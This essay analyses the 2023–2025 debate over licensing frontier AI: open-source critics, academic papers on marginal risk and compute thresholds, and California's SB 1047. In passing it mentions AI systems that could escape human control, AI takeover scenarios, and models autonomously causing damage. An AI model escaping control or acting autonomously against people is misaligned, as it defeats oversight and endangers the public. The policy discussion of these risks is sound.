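Someone with a model's weights can fine-tune it, study its internals and use it to build a better one, while a customer of the restricted service can do much less. Google had already used AI to design neural networks, and researchers had trained some models on the output of others. Howard expected this use of AI to improve AI to widen the leaders' advantage, and he thought licensing would make things worse because newcomers would need permission to catch up. The licensing board could become "the most powerful group in the world", and companies would have a strong incentive to capture it.

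Power was already concentrated without any licences, because OpenAI, Google and Anthropic chose to keep their best weights private and few others could afford to compete. But a strict enough licensing law could also have stopped Meta from releasing Llama 2, which came out eight days after Howard's essay under a licence that let most businesses build on it. CSET (2023), a research centre at Georgetown University, described the release as a sign of a growing divide in the industry. Howard's argument also gets stronger as open models improve, because a law that keeps the public several years behind the leading companies does more harm if the public would otherwise be only months behind.

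A more difficult problem for Howard is that his argument depends on AI becoming extremely powerful. He says that if progress stalls, the proposed rules would be unnecessary and might cause some regulatory capture, but "we can live with it". He is alarmed by the case where AI becomes the most powerful technology in history, but then giving everyone full access also gives it to people who want to kill on a large scale. Howard replies that most people are not "Bad Guys", and that society is safer when experts everywhere can use the best models to find and counter threats. This is plausible for hacking, where defenders can often fix a flaw quickly, but less so for engineered pandemics, where one attacker might be enough and a vaccine takes months to make and distribute.

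Howard also thought that restrictions would fail. Thieves could bribe or blackmail an employee and then easily copy the weights. Hundreds of companies, and most governments, could afford the roughly $100 million that a leading model cost. Ordinary people could pool their computers over the internet, as volunteers had done to study proteins and search for alien signals, and gamers' machines had more total computing power than those used for AI. Preventing this would mean monitoring everyone's chips. Howard quoted a paper in which Shavit called such policing of personal computers "highly unacceptable on ethical grounds". He concluded that the rules could work only with global surveillance and the bombing of unauthorised data centres, which Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, had suggested.

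This is the weakest part of the essay. A run of 10^26 operations would take about 25,000 A100 chips a year. Gamers own enough chips in total, but chips in a training run have to exchange results constantly, and home internet connections are thousands of times slower than data-centre cables. Llama, Falcon, DeepSeek and Kimi all came from organisations with large clusters, which a government can find without searching homes. Theft is a more serious threat, but *Frontier AI Regulation* raised it too and proposed security requirements. A rule that doesn't stop everyone can also be useful if it delays most of the people who would otherwise get a dangerous model.

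The claims that restrictions would concentrate power and that they would not work also seem to contradict each other. Howard answers that restrictions would fail selectively. Rich companies, governments and criminals would get the full models, while law-abiding people would be left with the restricted service. This is a reasonable worry about any rule that is easy to evade, and supporters of licensing can answer it only by showing that they can keep weights from thieves as well as from the public.

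Howard wanted governments to regulate the use of AI instead. The law usually punishes the person who misuses a tool, and punishes its maker only for negligence. He argued that developing a model is never harmful in itself, because a model does nothing until someone uses it. He supported the AI Act's rules for high-risk applications, and he wanted companies to disclose when they connect AI to sensitive infrastructure, with safety checks required first in some cases. Governments could also protect dangerous equipment, such as machines that print DNA. Howard thought AI would help defenders find weak points in these systems, since an AI must be able to identify a weakness before it can exploit it.

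Anderljung and colleagues had already given the main replies, that criminals ignore rules about use and that harm can begin before release, through theft or internal use. Fixing a known weakness can also take years. Howard admitted that securing every DNA printer would be "a big job", but thought it would be much smaller than restricting every computer. That comparison is less favourable if the alternative is to inspect a few dozen very large training runs, and governments could also do both.

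Howard's last argument was for patience, because bad rules are hard to undo once somebody profits from them and he thought there was plenty of time. He cited a forecast by Ted Sanders of OpenAI and Ari Allyn-Feuer of the drug company GSK, who put the chance of transformative artificial general intelligence by 2043 at under 1%. That number now looks far too confident, but the worry about undoing mistakes doesn't depend on it. The Center for AI Policy's 2024 bill later illustrated that worry by making rules easier to tighten than to loosen. Howard returned to the subject in June 2024 in *What policy makers need to know about AI*, where he analyzed California's SB 1047 using a distinction between releasing weights and deploying a system.

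### The critics of the Center for AI Policy

Open-source developers had a safety group's own licensing proposal to criticise from 28 August 2023, when Larsen (2023) published *Introducing the Center for AI Policy (& we're hiring!)*. Larsen wrote that governments would probably have to prevent unsafe AI development "for multiple years", and that the group's legislation was meant to give them that ability. The argument that followed on LessWrong, a forum where many safety researchers write, was unusually well informed. Several of the critics worked on AI safety themselves, including Quintin Pope, who did alignment research, and Nora Belrose, who led EleutherAI's interpretability work.

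Pope asked whether the group was deliberately targeting Llama 2. As he understood the proposal, the government would have to review each of the 3,276 Llama 2 models he had found on Hugging Face, and could withdraw any of them at any time. He also expected the limit on training tokens to soon cover image generators, affecting the hobbyists who make and share custom versions. Pope thought people would increasingly express themselves through such models, as they do through the internet, so he saw the licensing power as a power of censorship.

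Belrose mainly objected that nobody could enforce the rules without "superintelligence-powered universal surveillance", and that a failed attempt would do more harm than good. When another commenter suggested that the group had not thought much about its thresholds, she replied that this would be damning in a different way, because thinking carefully about policy was the group's whole job.

Stella Biderman, the head of EleutherAI, expected big companies to ignore the law and pay the fines while small developers stopped work and waited for permission. Modest fines do carry this risk, but a law can set penalties high enough that even OpenAI would have to comply. Biderman also doubted that the American government could legally regulate models that their makers never release. When someone pointed to the rules on drugs and weapons, she answered that Congress's power over commerce "doesn't let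 the government institute prior restraint on speech". Duffield made the same objection to the group's full bill eight months later.

1a3orn thought an authority with power over thousands of models would either examine each application closely and become so unpopular that Congress abolished it, or approve everything without looking. It might even be too strict and too lax at once, as 1a3orn believed the Food and Drug Administration is when it blocks good drugs and approves useless ones. 1a3orn added that lawmakers need to be much more careful than start-ups because they don't find out about their mistakes as quickly.

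The two sides also disagreed about how many people the proposal would affect. The Center for AI Policy had said it would leave the vast majority of AI developers alone. Larsen had in mind people working on things like image classifiers, self-driving cars and weather forecasts, most of whom would have been unaffected. After objections, he changed the wording to acknowledge people who build on the big labs' models. One critic gave him credit for the change but thought the new wording still understated the proposal's reach. About 2,000 of the 15,000 preprints posted that year in one AI category concerned language models, and the most popular version of Llama 2 had over 500,000 downloads.

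One commenter who took the danger seriously thought the critics were right about the proposal's reach, and that this was unavoidable. Suppose that a training run of 10^27 FLOP would be dangerous with current methods, and that algorithms become twice as efficient every year. Ten years later, a run a thousand times smaller would be just as dangerous:

10^24 × 2^10 ≈ 10^27

Any compute threshold that stays safe for a decade therefore has to start low or fall over time, and either way it will eventually cover most people who work with generative AI. The commenter urged the group to say so openly. On this view, the low thresholds were not simply careless, but developers were right to expect that a rule aimed at a few large companies would later reach them.

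Others defended the idea of a regulator. One commenter agreed with most of the practical objections but doubted that they were the critics' real reasons, since the critics mostly didn't believe that AI was likely to kill everyone. The commenter argued that any tool strong enough to stop a runaway AI would seem dystopian if governments applied it to ordinary technology, and that it belonged with controls on nuclear and biological weapons. There was some truth in the claim about motives, since 1a3orn wrote in the same discussion that no story of a takeover by language models, of any size, had ever made sense to them. But as another participant replied, a policy's problems are still problems whatever motivates the person who points them out.

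Larsen had seen the risk of a backlash. He told the forum that he had consulted many people in AI governance before launching, and that some senior people among them were pessimistic. He also said the project might do damage, including by "increasing the polarization of AI".

### People who lost faith in AI safety

1a3orn gave the most detailed explanation of why someone might turn against the safety movement. LessWrong had long brought together people who expected an AI catastrophe soon, people who thought even a 0.1% chance of one was worth working on, and people who were just interested in how intelligence works. 1a3orn wrote that over the preceding months the most worried faction had begun pushing for laws that would harm things the others cared about, and had mentioned the harm mainly to play it down.

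1a3orn also complained about loaded terms such as "AI proliferation" and about introductory material written to persuade newcomers. To 1a3orn, all this felt like a "betrayal of intellectual standards". 1a3orn apologised for sounding bitter, and wanted to be able to read a proposal from one of these organisations without expecting it to hide something.

A more worried member of the forum answered that people should say what they believe, and that he didn't much care about preserving the coalition. He thought it was fair to say that AI's capabilities were growing faster than anyone's ability to control them, a claim 1a3orn had called dubious. He defended the movement's honesty fairly well, but his reply also confirms that the coalition was breaking up.

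The Center for AI Policy's draft probably made this distrust worse, because the organisation claimed that its rules would affect few developers although its token limit covered almost every recent open language model. But the draft can't have caused all of the distrust, since 1a3orn had complained about one-sided advocacy nearly two months earlier.

Other forum users described similar changes. One had liked AI safety when it meant research on alignment and interpretability, but thought it had turned into fear and opposition to progress, open source and competition. This user gave OpenAI as the clearest example, and worried that governments would ban open models and OpenAI would then stop at GPT-4. Another wrote that people who put the chance of catastrophe at 10% used to be natural allies of those who put it above 80%. In this user's view, the second group now wanted rules so strict that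 they might themselves lead to disaster, either through totalitarianism or because governments would handle alignment worse than companies.

However, because of new studies, one participant in the August discussion again thought that AI doom deserved a little worry.

These accounts come from a handful of people, most of them pseudonymous, on forums where the arguments were already familiar. We can't infer from them how many developers changed their minds. They are better evidence of why some did, and the reasons given are strict regulation in general, secrecy and dishonest advocacy. Only 1a3orn's account is tied to a particular licensing draft.

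### Organisations and alliances

In July 2023, the groups that had written to the European Parliament in April followed up with a paper. Parliament had by then adopted its own version of the AI Act, with duties for foundation models in a new Article 28b. *Supporting Open Source and Open Science in the EU AI Act*, by Creative Commons, EleutherAI, GitHub, Hugging Face, LAION and Open Future, asked for "proportional requirements" that would treat open-source development differently from commercial products. Open Future said when it announced the paper on 26 July that Parliament's new rules had prompted it, and that the groups wanted to influence the final negotiations that autumn.

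The groups also asked for more precise definitions of AI components, recognition that open-source developers and researchers don't profit from AI, and permission for some testing in real-world conditions, according to WinBuzzer's *Hugging Face, GitHub, and Others* (2023). They accepted that foundation models needed safeguards. They mostly wanted lawmakers to stop treating people who post code or weights for others to use as if they were selling a finished product. GitHub's *How to get AI regulation right for open source* called that incompatible with the way open-source projects work. The groups also hoped for influence beyond Europe, because they thought the Act could "set a global precedent", according to Akin Gump's *Technology Organizations Address Open-Source Development in EU AI Act* (2023).

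No single company led this effort. News reports listed GitHub and Hugging Face first, but a commenter under *Specific arguments against open source LLMs* pointed out that EleutherAI and Open Future had co-written the text, and that EleutherAI and LAION arguably mattered more than GitHub in large open models. GitHub's part doesn't fit the view of the dispute as open-source developers against big technology companies, since GitHub belongs to Microsoft, whose president supported licensing.

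Morrison (2023), in *Will the EU AI Act be the death of open source*, reported one expert's opposing view that open-source AI can't be deployed safely because there is no easy way to take responsibility for misuse. The final Act partly met the groups' request by sparing open models some paperwork unless they pose a "systemic risk", which it presumes for models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP.

*It's Time to Fight for Open Source Again*, an undated essay by Daniel Jeffries that probably comes from the second half of 2023, had a much angrier tone. Jeffries began working with Linux in 1998, when Microsoft's leaders were attacking it as "communism" and a "cancer", and he later joined Red Hat, which sells open-source software. He believed that the same fight had begun again. He attacked the founder of Inflection AI, who he said wanted to outlaw advanced open models, along with effective altruists,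 MIRI's president and the EU. He called most of his opponents "well intentioned extremists" and accused the companies of using licences to keep out competitors. He saw no need to answer the arguments for extinction risk on their merits.

Jeffries's essay shows how easily a developer could see separate proposals as a single threat. He treated an AI company's interest in licences, a safety researcher's prediction of doom and a European law on high-risk uses as parts of a campaign to crush open-source AI, though they came from different people and would have had different effects. He drew on his experience with Linux to decide how to respond.

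On 31 October, the day after President Biden signed his executive order, Mozilla published its joint statement on safety and openness, timed for the UK's AI Safety Summit, which opened the next day. Mark Surman, the president of the Mozilla Foundation, led the effort with the researcher Camille François, and more than 70 people signed at first, including LeCun and Ng. The signatories accepted that people can misuse open models, but said the same was true of closed ones. They called the belief that only tight proprietary control could protect society "naive at best, dangerous at worst" and warned, much as Howard had, that hasty regulation could concentrate power. They asked governments to support independent research, public scrutiny and new competitors. They did not name a safety group or a bill.

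On the day the summit opened, Julian Togelius, a computer scientist at New York University, made a more libertarian argument in *AI safety regulation threatens our digital freedoms* (2023). He set aside the question of whether advanced AI threatens humanity and considered what it would mean to limit by law which systems people can develop and who can develop them.

IBM and Meta launched the AI Alliance on 5 December with more than 50 founding members. They included the chip makers AMD and Intel, Hugging Face, the Linux Foundation, many universities and Howard's fast.ai. The Alliance planned to build open models and tools for testing them, support a wider range of AI hardware, train people, and explain the benefits and risks of AI to the public and policymakers. It wasn't set up to campaign against licensing, but it gave open AI development a well-funded group of supporters just as lawmakers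 were starting to write bills. Some members also had commercial reasons to join. Meta gained free improvements to its models when outsiders worked on them, and AMD and Intel could sell more chips if AI development spread beyond Nvidia's biggest customers.

### What the critics were responding to

| Date | Statement | What it responded to |
| --- | --- | --- |
| April 2023 | Open Future and seven others' letter | EU AI Act |
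| By early July 2023 | *Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk* | Heavy AI regulation in general |
| July 2023 | Howard's essay | *Frontier AI Regulation* and the EU AI Act |
| July 2023 | Creative Commons, EleutherAI, GitHub, Hugging Face, LAION and Open Future's paper | EU AI Act |
| August 2023 | Pope, Belrose, Biderman and 1a3orn's comments | The Center for AI Policy's draft |
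| Probably late 2023 | Jeffries's essay | Calls for licences by AI companies, safety advocates and the EU AI Act |
| October 2023 | Mozilla's joint statement | Proprietary control and hasty regulation in general |
| November 2023 | Togelius's essay | Legal limits on AI development in general |
| November 2023 | Andreessen Horowitz's letter to President Biden | The executive order |
| December 2023 | AI Alliance launch | No particular proposal |
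| January 2024 | 1a3orn's essay on bans | Safety groups' proposals |

Only two of the eleven entries respond directly to campaign groups' proposals, and 1a3orn had a part in both. Howard's response to *Frontier AI Regulation* could count as a third, since many safety advocates shared its aims, but he treated the paper largely as the work of people connected to OpenAI and Google. The organisations with staff and lobbyists mostly cited the EU AI Act or spoke in general terms, which are hard to interpret. Signatories of Mozilla's statement, for example, may well have had licensing in mind without saying so.

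Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face worked together again in 2024 to comment on California's SB 1047. The bill did not require a licence, but Mozilla (2024) warned that it could seriously harm open source.

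## What did academics object to, and how divided were they?

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, published *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* in their newsletter, AI Snake Oil, on 10 June 2023, a month before *Frontier AI Regulation* appeared. They were responding mainly to OpenAI and to the Future of Life Institute's call for a pause. Over the next year or so, other academics questioned whether open weights added much danger and whether training compute was a sensible way to measure it. Some of the best-known researchers in the field, however, wanted governments to be ready to license.

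### Could a government run a licensing system?

Kapoor and Narayanan argued that someone with bad intentions would train a model without a licence, and that falling costs would make such training harder and harder to police. Between 2012 and 2019, the cost of training an image classifier to the same standard fell by a factor of 44. They also pointed to the first Falcon, a smaller predecessor of Falcon 180B, which took 60 days to train on 384 A100 chips. They put its training cost at under $1 million.

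That estimate uses the cheapest chip rental they found, $1.44 an hour. At the highest price, $4.10, training would cost about $2.3 million, which many organisations could still afford. If the chips ran at 40% of their peak, training took about 2.5 × 10^23 FLOP, which would have put this model over the Center for AI Safety's threshold, and the argument works very well against a threshold that low.

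This argument is weaker against a threshold that covers only the most powerful models. Kapoor and Narayanan accepted that such a threshold might be more feasible, but said it would "at most, buy a few years". A few years could matter a lot, depending on what people do with them. Larsen had said openly that he wanted to hold back unsafe development for multiple years, and Gladstone AI aimed for 18 months in its example.

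They also objected that licences would leave a handful of companies in control of the best models. If thousands of apps run on the same model, attackers can exploit one flaw in all of them, and a job applicant whom the model rates poorly may be turned down everywhere. The companies would also have great influence over which speech is acceptable and what users believe, and could dismiss critics in policy debates as uninformed outsiders. As in Howard's essay, this objection seems to conflict with the claim that nobody could enforce the rule, but here the two are mostly compatible, because licences could concentrate power for as long as they worked and then stop working.

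Kapoor and Narayanan didn't oppose all regulation. They wrote that open models need guardrails, and within three weeks they published ideas for regulating generative AI and called on companies to publish transparency reports.

In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024), a group based mainly at Stanford, examined how an agency would issue licences, starting with what test it would use. A car crash test works because it imitates real crashes, but nobody knows all the uses of a general-purpose model when its developer applies for a licence. The agency would also have to decide which of a developer's frequent updates are big enough to need a new licence.

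The agency wouldn't need a standard for every use if the licence covered only a few catastrophic abilities, such as helping to make a pathogen. It would still need to decide how much ability is too much. The Center for AI Policy's 2024 bill included rubrics for this but didn't set a passing score.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) already licenses AI in medical devices, and had approved 950 such devices by August 2024. But its drug reviews show how slow licensing can be. Guha and colleagues report that the median review of a standard drug application took 10.1 months in 2018, even after great improvement over earlier decades. Open models now trail closed ones by about three to eight months, so a closed model that waited 10 months for approval could be less capable on release than models anyone can download.

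They also worried about cost. Bringing a new drug to market costs a median of $1.1 billion, which few companies can afford. Strict AI licences could likewise favour established companies or act as a partial ban, and could make it harder for outsiders to find a model's faults.

The Stanford group was also sceptical of milder rules, doubting that the criteria for registering models would track risk. Reporting requirements like the executive order's have the same problem. In *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* (2023), a Stanford HAI policy brief on the same work, the group preferred reports of harmful incidents and outside audits under government oversight, which would let officials learn about the risks without a huge new staff.

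Some academics were more open to licences. In *An FDA for AI?*, the Harvard researchers Carpenter and Ezell discussed the "plausibility" of FDA-style approval for frontier AI as well as its pitfalls. They concluded that it would fit badly if governments applied it simplistically. The regulated product is hard to define, and the harms are too uncertain for anyone to estimate their probability reliably.

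### Did open weights add danger?

In an MIT class exercise in 2023, students with no scientific training spent an hour asking chatbots how to cause a pandemic. The chatbots suggested four pathogens and explained how people could make them. The exercise got a lot of press, but Guha and colleagues found that browsing Wikipedia gave substantially similar pointers, so the exercise didn't show that chatbots made dangerous information any easier to get.

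Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, turned this point into a method for assessing marginal risk. It has six steps. One of their worked examples is a hacker who uses an open model to find security holes in software:

1. **Identify the threat.** Researchers should say what the misuse is, who would do it and with what resources. Here the attackers range from lone hackers to states.
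2. **Describe the existing risk.** Hackers already had free tools that search for holes automatically. They need to find only one hole, while defenders have to close them all.
3. **Describe the existing defences.** Defenders can run the same tools first, put several layers of protection around a system, and pay people who report flaws.
4. **Look for evidence of marginal risk.** Kapoor and colleagues knew of no case in which a malicious user had succeeded at this with an open model. Closed models weren't an obvious obstacle either. When shown code with a recently discovered flaw, both ChatGPT and Llama 2 70B spotted it. Honest programmers ask the same question, so a company can't easily tell who is planning an attack.
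5. **Ask how easily people could defend against the new risk.** Defenders can use models too, and researchers had already used them to improve a popular tool for finding bugs.
6. **State the uncertainties and assumptions.** The analysis assumes that defenders keep better access to the best tools and invest in using them, and that better models won't dramatically change the balance between attack and defence.

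They concluded that the marginal risk was low at the time. The last assumption matters, though, because a licence for future models is meant for the case where that assumption is wrong.

The framework can also count against open models. Kapoor and colleagues found a considerable marginal risk from sexual images of people made without their consent. People could already make these with Photoshop, but someone can fine-tune an open image model to depict a particular person and then share it with people who have no technical skill. Many such models run on a laptop or phone, so the researchers thought stopping their spread was generally infeasible. They suggested cracking down on the fine-tuned models and the images instead.

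They then scored seven earlier studies, one for each kind of misuse, and found the risk analysis incomplete in all but the study of child sexual abuse material. The study of biological weapons identified the threat clearly but didn't compare an open model with information already on the internet. Seger and colleagues' paper on open release, scored for its analysis of hacking, didn't describe how common malware attacks already were or compare open models with web searches or closed models.

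Kapoor and colleagues said that an incomplete study isn't necessarily flawed, though it can't show on its own that open weights make society less safe. They assessed only seven studies, and the framework they used was newer than those studies.

The method doesn't include weighing a model's benefits against its risks, so it can't determine whether a developer should release the weights. Nor can it be used to assess dangers nobody has thought of. It also covers only deliberate misuse. Kapoor and colleagues left out AI takeover scenarios, calling them speculative, but those scenarios worried many safety advocates most.

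Several of the 25 authors worked for organisations with a stake in open models, including Meta, GitHub, Hugging Face and EleutherAI. These affiliations are a reason to check the examples carefully, but the six questions are reasonable regardless of who asks them.

### Is compute a good measure of risk?

*On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) was the fullest attack on compute thresholds. Sara Hooker headed the research lab of Cohere, a company that sells language models, and had contributed to *Frontier AI Regulation* a year earlier. She called the relationship between compute and risk "highly uncertain and rapidly changing" and concluded that thresholds in their current form would probably fail to reduce risk.

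Her main evidence was that small models increasingly beat large ones. Meta's Llama 3 8B, for example, easily outperforms Falcon 180B with less than a twentieth of the parameters. However, parameters aren't compute. Meta trained the smaller model on about 15 trillion tokens:

6 × (8 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP

That's about a fifth of the compute used to train Falcon 180B. The example still supports Hooker, since the better model used less compute, but the difference in compute is much smaller than the difference in parameter counts.

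Developers can also improve a finished model by letting it do more computing before it answers, and a training threshold doesn't count that computing. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) still lists this as a gap. Hooker also noted that neither the executive order nor the EU's AI Act justified the threshold it chose. Some known harms, such as leaking private training data, get worse with scale well below 10^25 FLOP, while no model then in use met the order's threshold.

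Hooker suggested combining several measures into a risk index and replacing fixed thresholds with ones that adjust automatically to cover a certain top share of each year's models. This would limit growth in the number of covered models. But a developer couldn't be sure before training whether its model would fall in that share, and the rule would cover the leading models even in a year when none of them was dangerous.

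Heim and Koessler (2024), of the Centre for the Governance of AI, replied to Hooker by name in *Training Compute Thresholds*. They agreed that compute is a "very crude proxy" for risk, because compute only roughly predicts a model's error, error only roughly predicts its abilities, and abilities only roughly predict the harm it could do. They still defended compute as a first filter, arguing that direct tests of a model's abilities are better evidence but come too late to serve as one, and that developers can't easily evade the filter by using less compute, since this usually produces a weaker model.

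Heim and Koessler argued that compute, as a crude measure, should trigger only light duties, such as notifying the government and testing the model. The test results should then determine most safety measures. They would let governments require a few precautions based on compute alone, as long as developers could drop any that proved unnecessary.

By this standard, the executive order used compute well, and the Center for AI Policy's 2024 bill roughly did too. The Center for AI Safety's 10^23 FLOP trigger for licences and the outright compute caps fail badly. Much of the dispute between Hooker and her critics therefore concerns rules like the executive order's. The best-known academic defence of compute thresholds gives little support to the strictest proposals of 2023.

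Opinion outside universities was divided along similar lines. The Hyperdimensional newsletter article *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* called thresholds "fine" for getting the biggest companies to talk to the government, but probably ineffective for rules that impose real costs. The number of covered models is another problem. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gave a median forecast of 81 models above 10^26 FLOP by the end of 2028, and 165 above 10^25. An agency could probably read 81 reports, but deciding 81 licence applications, with appeals, would take much more work.

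### Ng and LeCun

Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun reached far more people than these papers did. In October 2023, Ng told the Australian Financial Review that some large technology companies were spreading fear of human extinction because they would rather not compete with open source. LeCun told the Financial Times the same month that regulating AI research and development would be counterproductive, and accused leading companies of seeking regulatory capture in the name of safety. In a public exchange with Max Tegmark, head of the Future of Life Institute, he wrote that Tegmark, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio were giving ammunition to people who wanted to ban open AI research.

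Ng taught at Stanford and LeCun at New York University, but both also had commercial interests in the debate. Ng ran a fund that starts AI companies. LeCun was chief AI scientist at Meta, so he was defending his employer's decision to release Llama. Their interests don't make them wrong about capture, and the companies they accused had interests too. But their statements are weak evidence of what academics in general thought.

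### The academics who wanted governments ready to license

Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023) took nearly the opposite view in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*. Bengio and Hinton had shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with LeCun. They and their colleagues posted the paper that October, and *Science* published it the following May. Its 25 authors include Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook, and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman.

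"Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress" argued that governments "must be prepared to license" the development of exceptionally capable future systems, such as ones that could escape human control. It said governments should also be ready to halt development, restrict access to such systems, and require security that could keep out hostile states. These controls would last until developers had adequate protections.

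For near-future frontier models, they wanted companies to register key information, report incidents, and give outside auditors deep access from the start of development. Developers would also have to make a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the risks are acceptable. Strict requirements would take effect automatically if AI reached certain levels of capability, and relax if progress slowed.

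Bengio and colleagues proposed much more than the executive order required, but their proposal was far from those with the lowest thresholds in 2023. They gave no compute figure and didn't mention open weights. They wanted the closest scrutiny for the few most powerful systems, trained on "billion-dollar supercomputers", whereas Llama 2 70B cost a few million dollars at most to train. They also wanted to protect low-risk academic research from unnecessary bureaucracy. However, their access controls would prevent open release of the most dangerous future systems.

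Bengio and colleagues differed from Kapoor and colleagues most clearly on who has to prove what. Kapoor and colleagues wanted evidence of a significant marginal risk before governments considered further intervention. Bengio and colleagues wanted developers to show that their plans were safe enough, because tests can reveal a dangerous ability but can't reliably rule one out. Waiting for evidence could mean acting only after a model's weights are public, when the release can't be reversed. But requiring proof of safety could block harmless models indefinitely, since no one knew how to provide it for a very capable system. Which risk seems worse depends largely on how likely someone thinks a catastrophe is.

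Their own figures partly support Kapoor and Narayanan on enforcement. They estimated that training algorithms become 2.5 times more efficient each year and chips 1.4 times more cost-effective, which together make the same capability about 3.5 times cheaper. After three years:

3.5^3 ≈ 43

A model that costs $100 million today would then cost about $2.3 million. Licences could therefore delay the spread of such models for a few years but probably not much longer, and the case for licensing depends on what researchers achieve in that time. Bengio and colleagues wanted large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use.

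This side also had company ties. Jeff Clune advised Google DeepMind, Anca Dragan joined it after co-writing the paper, and several other authors had founded or led companies.

Many academics don't belong clearly to one side. Dawn Song of Berkeley co-wrote both the *Science* paper and the marginal-risk paper. Hooker had worked on *Frontier AI Regulation* before she criticized compute thresholds.

Signature counts can't measure how many academics held each view, because people choose what to sign. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. Depending on how the question was worded, 38% to 51% gave at least a 10% chance that advanced AI would lead to an outcome as bad as human extinction. This suggests that serious worry was common, but a worried researcher could still oppose licences. The figures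 also combine academics with company researchers.

### The California report

In September 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed the AI safety bill SB 1047 and asked three experts for advice on how to regulate AI. One of them, the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, had publicly opposed the bill. The others were Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, the president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Rishi Bommasani, who had co-led the marginal-risk paper, was one of the two lead writers of their report. Six of the eleven people who wrote the Stanford critique of licensing took part in the work.

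Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, took no position on any particular bill, and licensing isn't among their eight principles. They favoured making companies publish more about their safety practices and testing, protecting whistleblowers, and giving outside evaluators legal protection. They also proposed a system for reporting harmful incidents, compulsory for developers and voluntary for users. They said thresholds should be easy to revise, and officials should be able to replace compute with another measure if it stops working.

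Most of this is close to what the Stanford group had recommended in 2023, so the critics' support for regulation wasn't new. It also overlaps a good deal with the measures Bengio and colleagues wanted immediately. Bengio, Narayanan and Markus Anderljung reviewed a draft, though that doesn't mean they endorsed it.

Bommasani and colleagues kept their focus on marginal risk, but they didn't think governments had to wait for harm before acting. They thought AI policy could draw on simulations, theory and the history of other industries, just as people can predict that a nuclear weapon would cause extensive damage without seeing one explode.

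They also reported that the evidence on biological and other weapons of mass destruction had grown, even in the three months since their draft. OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94% of expert virologists, and the company said its models were nearly able to help novices create known biological threats. The makers of these closed models could still add safeguards, but open models were only months behind, so the same concern would soon apply to weights that anyone could download.

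## Did California's SB 1047 provoke the same opposition without a licence?

California's Senate Bill 1047 tested how critics would treat a safety bill that left licensing out. Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced it on 7 February 2024 with the same 10^26 threshold as President Biden's executive order. Developers would not have needed anyone's permission to train or release a model. But the bill added safety duties and penalties that the order lacked, and one of its three co-sponsors was the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the political arm of the group that had asked for licences at 10^23 FLOP a year earlier. (In California, a sponsor is an outside organisation that backs a bill and often helps to write it. The other two were Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action.)

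SB 1047 did not require a licence, yet opponents mounted a much bigger campaign against it than against the executive order. The bill and the order differed in several ways, so comparing them can't show how much any one difference mattered, but the opponents explained their objections in detail.

### The February text

The first version, the California Senate's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), required a developer to decide before training a model whether it could make a "positive safety determination". A developer could make one if it could reasonably exclude the possibility that the model would have a hazardous capability or come close to one. Hazardous capabilities included helping someone cause mass casualties with a biological, chemical or nuclear weapon, enabling at least $500 million of damage through cyberattacks on critical infrastructure,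 and autonomously doing that much damage through conduct that would be criminal if a person did it. A capability counted only if the harm would be significantly harder to cause without a covered model.

The developer made this judgement itself. It then sent a certificate explaining the basis for it, under penalty of perjury, to a new state office called the Frontier Model Division. It didn't have to wait for a reply. Most of the bill's other duties no longer applied, and the developer could publish the weights.

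A developer that couldn't rule out a hazardous capability could usually still train the model. But it had to protect the weights from theft, follow official guidance and industry best practice, write a detailed safety plan, and be able to shut the model down. After training, it would test the model and could rule out hazardous capabilities then. If it still couldn't, it had to add safeguards against misuse before release, and hold the model back if an unreasonable risk remained. The state attorney general could sue developers that broke the rules. Penalties could reach 10% of the cost of developing the model, excluding labour, and 30% for later violations.

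| February clause | Effect on someone releasing weights | Effect on someone fine-tuning them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Safety determination | Has to allow for outsiders retraining the model or removing its safeguards | No duty |
| Certificate under penalty of perjury | Has to swear to the basis for a forecast | No duty |
| Shutdown capability | Applies without a determination; hard to guarantee for downloaded copies | Could lose the model if the shutdown reached every copy |
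| Safeguards before release | Apply without a determination; have to stop people from making a dangerous version | Has to follow the original developer's "reasonable requirements" |
| Frontier Model Division | Issues guidance and charges fees | No direct duty |

The bill put almost all the duties on the original developer, so hobbyists fine-tuning a large open model had little to fear directly, but they risked having no such model to fine-tune because nobody would release one. A company that couldn't make the determination could still offer a closed model through an API, with filters and monitoring, but it had no similar fallback if it wanted to publish the weights, because anyone could then remove the safeguards.

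Developers whose models trailed the leaders had an easier route. They could make the determination if their model would score lower on every relevant benchmark than a model that already had one. An open developer could therefore have relied on any determination a closed rival had made for a higher-scoring model.

The shutdown clause was badly drafted because it covered all copies and derivatives on computers in the possession "of a person", without specifying which person. The duty was easy to meet if that meant the developer, but if it meant anyone, no developer of an open model without a determination could comply.

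The threshold was also less firm than it looked. The bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations in 2024, and any model that developers could expect to perform about as well. Algorithms improve, so cheaper models would have come under the second part. If training becomes 2.5 times more efficient each year, as Bengio and colleagues estimated in 2023, then after three years a developer could match the 2024 model with:

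10^26 ÷ 2.5^3 ≈ 6.4 × 10^24 FLOP

That is about a sixth of what Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis for a hearing on 2 April, the bill still contained the performance clause. Wiener had agreed to delete "in 2024" from the clause, which would have left it unclear which year's models to compare with. People who said that spring that the bill could reach well beyond a few giant models had a point.

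### The changes by June

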